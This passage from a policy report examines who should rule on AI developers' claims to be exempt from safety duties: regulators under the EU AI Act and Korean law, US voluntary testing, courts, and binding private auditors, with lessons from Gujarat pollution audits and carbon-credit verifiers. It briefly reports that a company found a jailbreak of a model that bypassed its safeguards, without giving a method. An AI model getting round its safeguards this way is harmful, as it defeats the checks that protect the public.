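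Suppose Harrow asks a regulator to exempt its model, and the regulator publishes a notice listing the model's version, the harms the claim covers and the tests Harrow ran. Vale, a fictional competitor, spends $200,000 preparing an objection. If the dispute lasts an extra 98 days, the gap in the tariff data, and each day of Harrow's burden is worth $5,000 to Vale, Vale gains $490,000. It would profit from objecting even if it were sure to lose, unless it also expected to pay more than $290,000 in costs. But suppose Vale has a real finding, that after some fine-tuning the model completes 6 of the 40 laboratory tasks it failed in Harrow's tests. A cleared laboratory could repeat the work on Harrow's model and confirm the score without publishing the answers. Harrow might reply that its customers cannot fine-tune the model this way. The objection would then have revealed the most important fact,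 and the regulator would still have to judge whether someone could get around Harrow's restrictions.

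## Decision by a regulator, with review by courts

Even with Vale's test results, the regulator still has to decide whether Harrow is exempt. Regulators handle claims like this in three ways. They can rule before an exemption takes effect, so the developer stays under the safety duties until the regulator exempts it. They can confirm a developer's status when it asks, without requiring it to ask. Or they can let developers exempt themselves and later overturn the exemptions they find unjustified.

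An understaffed regulator often does nothing, and unless the law requires a ruling first, its silence leaves the developer's own judgment in force.

### Ruling first in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses the first method for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52 and the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, a claim goes through these steps:

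1. The provider estimates its training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, so it cannot wait for the finished model.
2. It reports the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page tells providers to send such documents through a secure platform called EU SEND.
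3. It may add arguments that the model presents no systemic risk. The guidelines advise it to include benchmark scores, or forecasts of them, as well as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools it expects the model to use.
4. The Commission assesses the arguments, taking into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.
5. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond and see its file. It gives reasons whether it accepts or rejects them.

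The early deadline means a provider may have to argue about a model it hasn't trained yet, a problem the California Chamber of Commerce also found in SB 1047. The EU reduces this problem by accepting forecasts. But under the European Commission's published text of Article 52, the provider submits its arguments with the notification, and the right to request a reassessment after six months covers only models that the Commission itself designated. The text therefore doesn't clearly give a provider another chance to argue if its finished model turns out weaker than it forecast.

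A provider can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, or that it matches them but still presents no systemic risk. The second argument is hard to make under the guidelines, which don't accept safeguards as a reason. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) would give it more weight, because it reads Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as the Act defines it. That definition takes account of a model's reach in the European market, so on this reading a very capable model with only a few hundred users might qualify for an exemption. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's courts may have to settle the question.

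The Commission can also act without a claim. It can designate a model that a provider failed to report, and fine the provider. It can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if the Commission earlier accepted the provider's arguments.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges the Commission to use this power on ESM3, a model that designs proteins. One obstacle is the Commission's own guidelines, which normally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The paper notes that the Commission could revise these guidelines on its own. A regulator can therefore in effect exempt a whole class of models by how it interprets a definition, without receiving a claim for exemption or explaining its decision.

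As of early December 2026, the Commission's public guidance on Article 52 mentioned no provider that had argued for an exception and no ruling on such a claim. Notifications are confidential, so there may be claims unknown to outsiders. Some disputes may also end informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first tool. Providers may also be reluctant to claim an exception, because the easiest way to win is to show that their model is well behind the competition, and they would not want customers to hear that.

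The EU has more experience with a nearly identical procedure in its Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest online platforms. A company that exceeds the Act's thresholds for size and users may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it should be exempt. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It exempted four other services, including Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, after investigating them for five months. It rejected the arguments of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in July 2024, about eight months after ByteDance sued.

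That record suggests that the Commission grants some exceptions and that courts can uphold its refusals. But the Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days for its first decision, while Article 52 of the AI Act sets no deadline. The platform cases also depended on how people were already using a service. A claim about an AI model may depend on what people will be able to do with it later, and a wrongful exemption could be much harder to reverse.

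### Confirmation on request in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, uses the second method. It places extra duties on companies with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, hiring, lending and energy. These duties include having a risk management plan and keeping the systems under human supervision.

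Under Article 33 of the Act, a company first reviews whether its system is high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm, and the minister may consult an expert committee. The implementing decree generally gives the ministry 30 days to answer, with one possible extension.

Letting companies ask the regulator for a ruling costs the government little, because it only has to examine systems whose status is in doubt. An honest company gets an answer before it spends money on compliance or launches a product that officials might later object to. But the companies that ask are probably not the ones that most need checking. A company that knows its claim is weak has good reason not to ask, since a refusal would remove any excuse for ignoring the safety requirements.

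The penalties do little to change this. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company that misjudged its status would normally face it only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it starts imposing fines. A law could give companies a stronger reason to ask for confirmation by setting a higher penalty for wrong classifications they never submitted for it.

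Confirmation also suits the kind of question Korean officials are asked. They can usually tell from a product's description whether it screens job applicants, but they would struggle to tell in 30 days whether a frontier model could help someone make a nerve agent.

### Overturning an exemption afterwards

The EU uses the third method for providers that declare under Article 6(3) that a system for a listed use is not high-risk. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the declaration must evaluate the system's classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline. The authority also informs the Commission and the other member states if the system is in use in other countries.

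Providers face fines if they miss the deadline or misclassify a system to avoid the Act's requirements. For breaches of a provider's duties, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time should not be fined under Article 80.

This is fair to honest providers, but it also lets a provider try a doubtful classification at little risk. To fine the provider for the classification itself, the authority has to prove a motive, which would be about as hard as proving perjury under SB 1047, especially if an outside law firm wrote the provider's file.

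A more basic problem is that an authority needs a reason to doubt an exemption before it evaluates the system. Article 80 lets authorities use the EU database to choose which systems to check, but providers no longer have to summarize their reasons for claiming an exemption there. An authority could still look for patterns, such as a company that registers ten hiring tools and calls all of them preparatory.

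Nobody has tested Article 80 yet, because the rules for these systems do not apply until December 2027. Many countries were also slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance. According to Mondaq, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model, so it would handle a model developer's own hiring tool.

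### Voluntary testing in the United States

No federal law requires frontier developers to submit their models for review, so a regulator has no review requirement to exempt them from. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary process instead. Developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and a classified benchmark measures the models' advanced cyber capabilities. The order expressly rejects mandatory licensing.

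In early August, officials privately presented the testing framework to AI companies. It covers only proprietary models and exempts open-weight ones, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, which relied on *The Wall Street Journal*. The exemption matters less while testing is voluntary, because any company can decline to take part. But if Congress later makes testing mandatory, it may well copy the exemption.

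Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a closed developer controls its model, the safeguards and when it is released, so the government can examine one product under fixed conditions. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people create thousands of variants, and a test of the original may be out of date within days while people still take it as a sign of official approval. Oktenli would instead test the systems people build with open models, including the tools and permissions they give them. He adds that mandatory tests would favor large companies that can withstand the delay. Open models, he argues, also let outside researchers look for flaws and let hospitals or power companies keep sensitive data on their own computers.

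Open models have real benefits, but the argument about variants supports testing them at least as much as it supports exempting them. If the original model can already help someone attack a power grid, that finding is still relevant after people modify the model. Testers can also fine-tune the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A bad result can keep the weights from spreading only if it comes before release. Testing deployed systems later would help with a hospital's chatbot, but it would miss an attacker who runs the model privately.

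Oktenli himself concludes that capability should trigger scrutiny, but an exemption based on how a developer releases its model does not follow that principle. A regulator could follow it by exempting open models below a set level of capability and testing the rest, though the government would have to reveal enough about its classified benchmark for developers to know whether their models are exempt.

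The government can also act without the voluntary process. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says that the order came after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. It did not result from a systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or saying what had changed.

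Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced no such order, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after its relationship with the Department of War broke down. The comparison does not prove unequal treatment, because Sexton's source for the similarity is an article about how well the two models write code, and he cites no comparable report to officials about GPT-5.5. But the government gave no reasons, so it cannot easily show that it treated the two companies alike. An exemption ruling would raise the same suspicion if the regulator published neither its standard nor its reasons.

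Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed making government review mandatory. Sexton also favors mandatory review, in which independent evaluators would have to determine whether a model is safe before its public release. Decisions to block a model would expire after a set time, and critical infrastructure operators could get access first. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that already tests models for companies that volunteer, is one candidate to do this work. Under such a law, an exemption would excuse a developer from the review itself, so Congress would have to decide whether CAISI could grant one without first doing much of the same testing.

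A president probably could not create such a system alone. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, partly because the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance. They think a licensing system could survive a free-speech challenge if it had adequate procedural safeguards. They are more concerned that the procedures agencies must follow may be too slow for AI.

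### What the courts can correct

A developer's first protection is a hearing before the regulator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works when the European Commission plans to fine a model provider. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can read the documents behind the findings with other companies' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full file. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach before it opens proceedings.

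These rules do not cover rulings on exemptions under Article 52. For those, the Commission's guidelines rely on the general right to be heard in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider gets a draft decision and access to its file but has no guaranteed number of days to respond.

If the Commission rejects a provider's claim, the provider has two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judges check whether the Commission got the facts right, gave adequate reasons and followed the law. On complex technical questions, they traditionally look for a manifest error rather than redo the assessment, so they will usually uphold a decision that could reasonably have gone either way.

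In the United States, the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984 required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress exempted models that pose no "significant" risk, a court would decide what "significant" means, unless Congress had clearly left that choice to the agency.

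If courts settle what the law's words mean, exemptions could be more stable than those for small refineries, because a new administration could not easily change those meanings. But a court may get a meaning wrong in a case about one unusual model, and Congress may take years to fix the mistake.

Courts still defer to agencies on facts and forecasts after *Loper Bright*, and most rebuttals are about these. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule requiring licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The Court reasoned that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. If an AI regulator explained why it believed that Harrow's model could not help build a weapon, a court would probably not substitute its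 own view.

Courts are also better at correcting wrongful refusals than wrongful exemptions. A developer whose claim fails can nearly always sue. Someone who thinks the regulator was too lenient must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually (in the EU) or causes them a concrete injury (in the United States). A slightly higher risk of a disaster that would affect everyone rarely meets either test. A regulator that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to grant doubtful claims. The public advocate discussed earlier could reduce this bias if the law gave it a right to appeal, although the US Constitution limits who can bring a case in federal court.

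The government can sometimes avoid ordinary judicial review by acting under a different law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for controls on commercial technology, exempts decisions made under it from the normal rules on judicial review of agencies. If the Fable 5 directive rested on that law, Anthropic could have raised constitutional objections but could not have brought the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. An AI law that required careful hearings would do little to protect developers if officials could get the same result through export controls.

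A bill drafted by Anthropic would give courts a much larger role. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

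Under that rule, a judge would decide whether to block a model, and the government would bear the burden of proof. This would protect developers from orders like the one against Fable 5, which may be part of its appeal to Anthropic. The FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the order at a hearing afterwards. American judges can issue temporary orders within days, so going to court first need not take long. The word "imminent" is a harder problem. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year may not pose an imminent risk today, even if its weights are about to become public and today may be the last chance to stop it.

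Suppose Harrow applies for an exemption in the EU, having trained its model with 20 times the threshold amount of compute. It would have had to notify the Commission before training, when it had no tests of the finished model to show. Its claim about weapons would be only part of the case, because the Commission would also consider how the model compares with the best models at other tasks, such as programming. If the Commission refused, Harrow could sue, but it would have to meet the duties during the case. If the Commission accepted, Harrow's competitor Vale would probably have no right to sue, and might learn of the decision only by noticing that the model was missing from the published list.

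### Testing the case for a regulator

The case for a regulator is that it answers to elected officials and can make decisions developers must follow, require them to disclose confidential information, and hold competitors to one standard. A private company has none of these powers unless a law grants them.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identified were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. A government that wants a regulator to decide exemptions usually has to give it new legal powers and cannot simply assign the task to an existing testing institute.

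The EU has given its regulator, the Commission, strong powers to access a provider's secrets. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the source code, the weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging so that it cannot see what the testers do. Few outside auditors could negotiate such terms. But Article 52 does not require the Commission to test a model before ruling on a claim, so the Commission could decide from the provider's paperwork alone.

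These powers are only useful if the regulator has people to use them, and the available figures are not encouraging:

| Body | Resources in 2026 | What observers think it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff in total, about 35 of them working on the most powerful models | Probably more than 150 people for the most powerful models |
| CAISI (United States) | A budget of $15 million | At least $100 million a year |

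The EU figures come from Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which attributes the estimate of 35 to a researcher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives almost the same number for the evaluation unit. The CAISI figures come from Sexton.

As a rough illustration, suppose 40 providers claim an exemption in the same year, and each claim takes three specialists 60 working days each. A unit of 36 people who each work 220 days a year has 7,920 working days, and the claims would take up 7,200 of them, or about 91 percent. That would leave little time for supervising the models that are not exempt, so the unit would probably spend less time on each claim. A higher compute threshold would remove many of the easy claims, but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, despite calls from experts and EU governments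 to do so.

More money would help, though Dagens PS notes that the AI Office's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector. A regulator could charge developers for reviewing their claims, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies over $4 million for most new applications. Such fees pay for staff but also make the regulator's budget depend partly on the companies it judges.

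That dependence can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Hatheway argues that CAISI is already too close to the companies, since it relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. A regulator can also be captured by adopting the industry's ideas. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still partly define what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For an exemption, a regulator could go further and set the tests and the stopping rule before the developer sees any results.

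Delay is a fair objection, but it affects some claims more than others. Sexton notes that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to decide. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, long after Europeans and Asians had started using it. If an AI regulator took that long, a model would be obsolete before the ruling came. A slow ruling need not delay a release in the EU, but if review were mandatory before release, a slow regulator could block the launch, and pressure to approve models quickly would be much greater.

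Political favor may be the most serious weakness, because it undermines the promise of equal treatment. Sexton warns that giving an executive agency power over releases would invite interference from the White House. The EU faces a similar risk because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A commissioner trying to settle a trade dispute might be more willing to grant an American developer an exemption.

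Published reasons make favoritism easier to detect. If the Commission exempted one model and refused another with the same test scores, the second provider could point to the difference in court. The Commission must already explain its decision to the provider, but Article 52 requires it to publish only the list of systemic-risk models. It could also publish each ruling with the secrets removed, as it does under the Digital Markets Act. A log of every contact between officials and interested companies would help too, since the Fable 5 directive began with a private warning and officials kept no such log for the tariff exclusions.

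Openness is harder when the government is also a customer. An army or intelligence service that relies on a model has a reason to want it exempt from rules that would slow it down. It may also want to punish a developer that refuses its terms. Officials could justify either decision with a plausible technical argument, and much of the evidence would be classified. A law could require the deciding office to be separate from any department that buys AI models, and bar officials who negotiate contracts from contacting it about pending claims. That would be hard to arrange under the current US framework, because the director of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, determines which models the framework covers.

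## Decision by a binding third-party auditor

One way to keep exemption rulings away from officials who buy AI models or negotiate trade deals is to give them to a private auditor. Outside auditors already examine some developers, but most of them can only report what they find. An audit is binding if its finding decides the developer's legal position unless somebody overturns it. A law can also give an audit less force than that:

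| Force of the audit | If the auditor supports the claim | If the auditor rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Published opinion | The developer's legal position stays the same | The legal position stays the same, though customers and insurers may react |
| Report the regulator must consider | The regulator rules, and must explain any disagreement | The regulator rules, and must explain any disagreement |
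| Required certificate | The developer can seek the exemption, but the regulator may still refuse it | The exemption never starts, or it lapses |
| Finding that only a court can overturn | The developer is exempt | The developer is not exempt |

The auditor is the decider only in the last row. Requiring the auditor's certificate gives it a veto, which protects the public better than it protects developers. In the earlier example, a decider caught 8 of 10 false claims and accepted 81 of 90 true ones. Suppose each claim also needs a certificate from an auditor that is equally accurate and errs independently. On average, 0.4 false claims and about 73 true ones would pass both checks, so about 0.55 percent of exemptions would be wrongful instead of 2.4 percent. That almost meets the 0.5 percent limit, but the decider and auditor together would refuse 17 true claims instead of 9. If both rely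 on the same test results from the developer, they will also tend to miss the same false claims, so the second check may add very little.

It also matters whether the auditor checks only that a developer followed its safety framework or also judges the framework itself. Suppose Harrow promises in its framework that outside chemists will try 40 laboratory tasks on every new model. An auditor can confirm from contracts and computer logs that they did, even if the tasks were far too easy. Deciding whether the tasks were hard enough requires judging the framework. An auditor has to do this to verify a claim that a model is harmless, because a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly and still have a dangerous model.

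### What current laws let auditors do

Illinois has the first state law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and to explain any deviations, according to a summary on Mondaq (2026). Skipping the audit can bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An unfavorable report carries no penalty by itself. The Attorney General could use it as a lead but would still have to prove a violation in court. The auditor checks only compliance, so a developer with a poor framework could still get a good report.

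California started by regulating auditors, through two laws Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise in AI risk apply for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it may help the developer's defense.

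Nine days later, Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 brought the deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked officials and outside experts whether large developers should have auditors on site.

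The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory outside testing. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. State officials would keep the power to order a shutdown. These changes need legislation, so California has rules about who may audit but does not yet require companies to undergo audits.

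The FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925) assigns the two kinds of audit by company size. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The IVO would send its reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have 7 days to give its opinion of that response.

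A bad assessment would not by itself force the developer to change anything. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would penalize very large developers for things like refusing access or misreporting the results, but not for falling short in the IVO's judgment. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary would decide whether to issue an emergency order. On the scale above, this is close to a report that the regulator must consider.

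The same bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and been ignored. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, obsolete methods and a loss of independence. The exception for ignored warnings is fair, but it gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

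The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding audit. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, which is a testing organization, usually private, designated by a national authority. These systems are mostly biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied the official technical standards, and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, and can demand access to the training data and, if necessary, the model. Without the certificate, the provider cannot legally sell the system. A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses listed in Annex III. The notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem in time.

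This gives a private firm real power, but not over exemptions. The certificate confirms that a system meets the Act's requirements and does not release it from any of them. A provider that declares that its hiring tool does only preparatory work does not need a notified body's agreement, and these bodies have no role in the Commission's rulings on general-purpose models.

None of these laws gives an auditor the power to rule on an exemption, nor would the FRONTIER bill. The governor's account of the California recommendations mentions no such power.

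### How much the auditor has to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At AAL-3, the auditor takes even less on trust, and at AAL-4 it can rule out material deception by the company.

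The paper calls for auditors to have access to the model's internals, the training process, the use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, with more access at higher levels. It recommends that every frontier developer start with AAL-1 and that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon, but it considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Several of its 48 authors work for organizations that would perform such audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in demand for audits. That makes their admission that the strongest audits are not yet feasible more credible.

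The missing levels matter especially for exemptions, because a developer gains more by misleading an auditor whose approval would release it from its duties. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Harrow's records hide a dangerous ability from the auditor. However carefully the auditor studies those records, its approval is at most 99 percent reliable, below the 99.5 percent required in the earlier example. An AAL-2 audit could still support an exemption where a mistake would do less harm, or where the auditor can test the model without relying on the developer's records.

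Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A binding certificate could work the same way. If the auditor approved a model that could not run code, the exemption would end on the day the developer gave the model that ability, without anyone having to open a case.

### Competition between private regulators

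Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who served in California's expert group, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed giving private firms a larger role in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their system has four parts:

1. The government sets an outcome that companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate, but does not prescribe the method.
2. It licenses private regulators, which devise their own rules and technology for achieving the outcome.
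3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The government monitors the private regulators and can take away the license of one that fails to deliver the outcome.

Competition should drive the private regulators to find cheaper and better ways to control risk, while the threat of losing their licenses should stop them from competing by being lenient. This system could allow exemptions if a private regulator could release a client from rules that were unnecessary for its model. If the government could measure the outcome, it would not have to understand each model.

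Self-driving cars crash often enough that a government could identify a careless regulator by measuring outcomes, but this is much harder for disasters that have never happened. If a lenient regulator let a client's chance of causing a catastrophe rise from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the catastrophe would still take 100 years on average to occur. With ten such clients, the first would take about ten years. Until then, the government would have to judge the private regulator by its methods and by near misses, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

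The government can also reward private regulators in the wrong way. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators with evolutionary game theory and warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behavior. Companies are likely to adapt to how hard the regulators look, which would leave regulators little reason to develop better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators always, except when they miss something they should have detected. But that works only if somebody checks the regulators' findings, as an experiment in India did.

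### Auditing pollution in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. The factories chose the auditors and often paid them too little to cover a careful audit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

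They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made several changes together over two years:

- They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of factories soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
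- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59 percent actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that faulty instruments are unlikely to produce. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited factories in both groups and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

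The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to factories under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. This matters because more accurate reports would be of little use if nobody acted on them. The regulator kept its power to punish factories throughout, so the experiment supports having independent auditors work for a strong regulator more than it supports replacing the regulator.

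The experiment cannot show which of the changes helped most, because the researchers introduced them together. A legislature that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

The California report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. No other current AI proposal comes close to the central change. Illinois and the FRONTIER bill let developers choose and pay their auditors. But the bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This could serve as a repeat check if officials ordered it at random and not only after something had gone wrong.

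The comparison with AI has limits. A technician can measure the same chimney the next day and expect a similar number, so a large difference suggests lying or incompetence. But two good laboratories might honestly disagree about whether a model could help a novice make a nerve agent. Paying auditors more when they agree with a second laboratory could then teach them to guess its conclusion. Repeat checks would work better for the parts of an audit that another team can reproduce, such as the model's score on a fixed set of tasks.

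### Verifiers in the carbon market

Auditors for the Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, had to make a judgment more like the one an AI exemption needs. The mechanism let projects that reduced emissions in developing countries earn credits, which companies and governments in richer countries could use to meet their climate targets. A project qualified only if it was "additional", meaning that the reductions would not have happened without the mechanism, and auditors had to judge whether that was true.

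A wind farm developer typically argued that its project would not be profitable enough without credits, for example because it would return 10 percent when investors wanted 12. The developer paid an accredited private verifier to check this argument. If the verifier approved, it asked the mechanism's executive board to register the project. Under the original rules, registration became final after eight weeks unless a country involved in the project or at least three board members requested a review. Because the verifier's opinion took effect by default, it had more force than an Illinois audit has.

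Later studies suggest that verifiers approved many projects they should have rejected:

- Schneider (2007) examined 93 registered projects and judged that additionality was unlikely or questionable for roughly 40 percent of them.
- Cames and colleagues (2016), in *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, found that 85 percent of the projects they covered had a low likelihood of delivering additional reductions without overstating them. Only 2 percent had a high likelihood.
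- Calel and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, studied Indian wind farms. They estimated that at least 52 percent of the approved credits went to projects that would very likely have gone ahead anyway.

These figures measure different things and are not strictly error rates. Cames and colleagues mostly rated types of project, so a sound project of a doubtful type would count against the system. The wind farm study used a more direct method, looking for subsidized projects that appeared more attractive to investors than others built without the credits, but it covers only one technology in one country. Even so, all three studies found a serious problem using different methods.

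Payment was probably only part of the cause. Project developers chose the assumptions in their profit forecasts, and a small change in the expected wind speed or interest rate could make a profitable project look unprofitable. Nobody could later prove the verifier wrong, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the credits. Buyers had little reason to complain, since a bad credit counted toward their targets as much as a good one.

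The executive board suspended DNV, one of the largest verifiers, in November 2008 and SGS in September 2009 over weaknesses in their work. Both were reinstated within a few months. Excluding them for long would have been hard, because many projects depended on a small number of verifiers.

A claim that an AI model is harmless has the same weakness, because it depends on a forecast built from evidence the developer selects. It is easier to check in one respect, because researchers can keep testing a model after its release and may find an ability the auditor missed, while nobody can observe what an Indian wind developer would have done without the credits. For the most dangerous models, though, researchers could find that ability too late.

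### Choosing and paying the auditor

Private auditors have some advantages over a regulator. They can pay more than government pay scales allow and hire more staff when claims pile up. A firm that tests models from several developers can also notice when one company's results look odd. It is less clear how independent of politics auditors would be. An auditor has no trade deal to negotiate, but if a minister can cancel its license, a threat to do so may influence its finding as much as an order would. Fixed grounds for cancellation and a right to appeal would reduce this risk.

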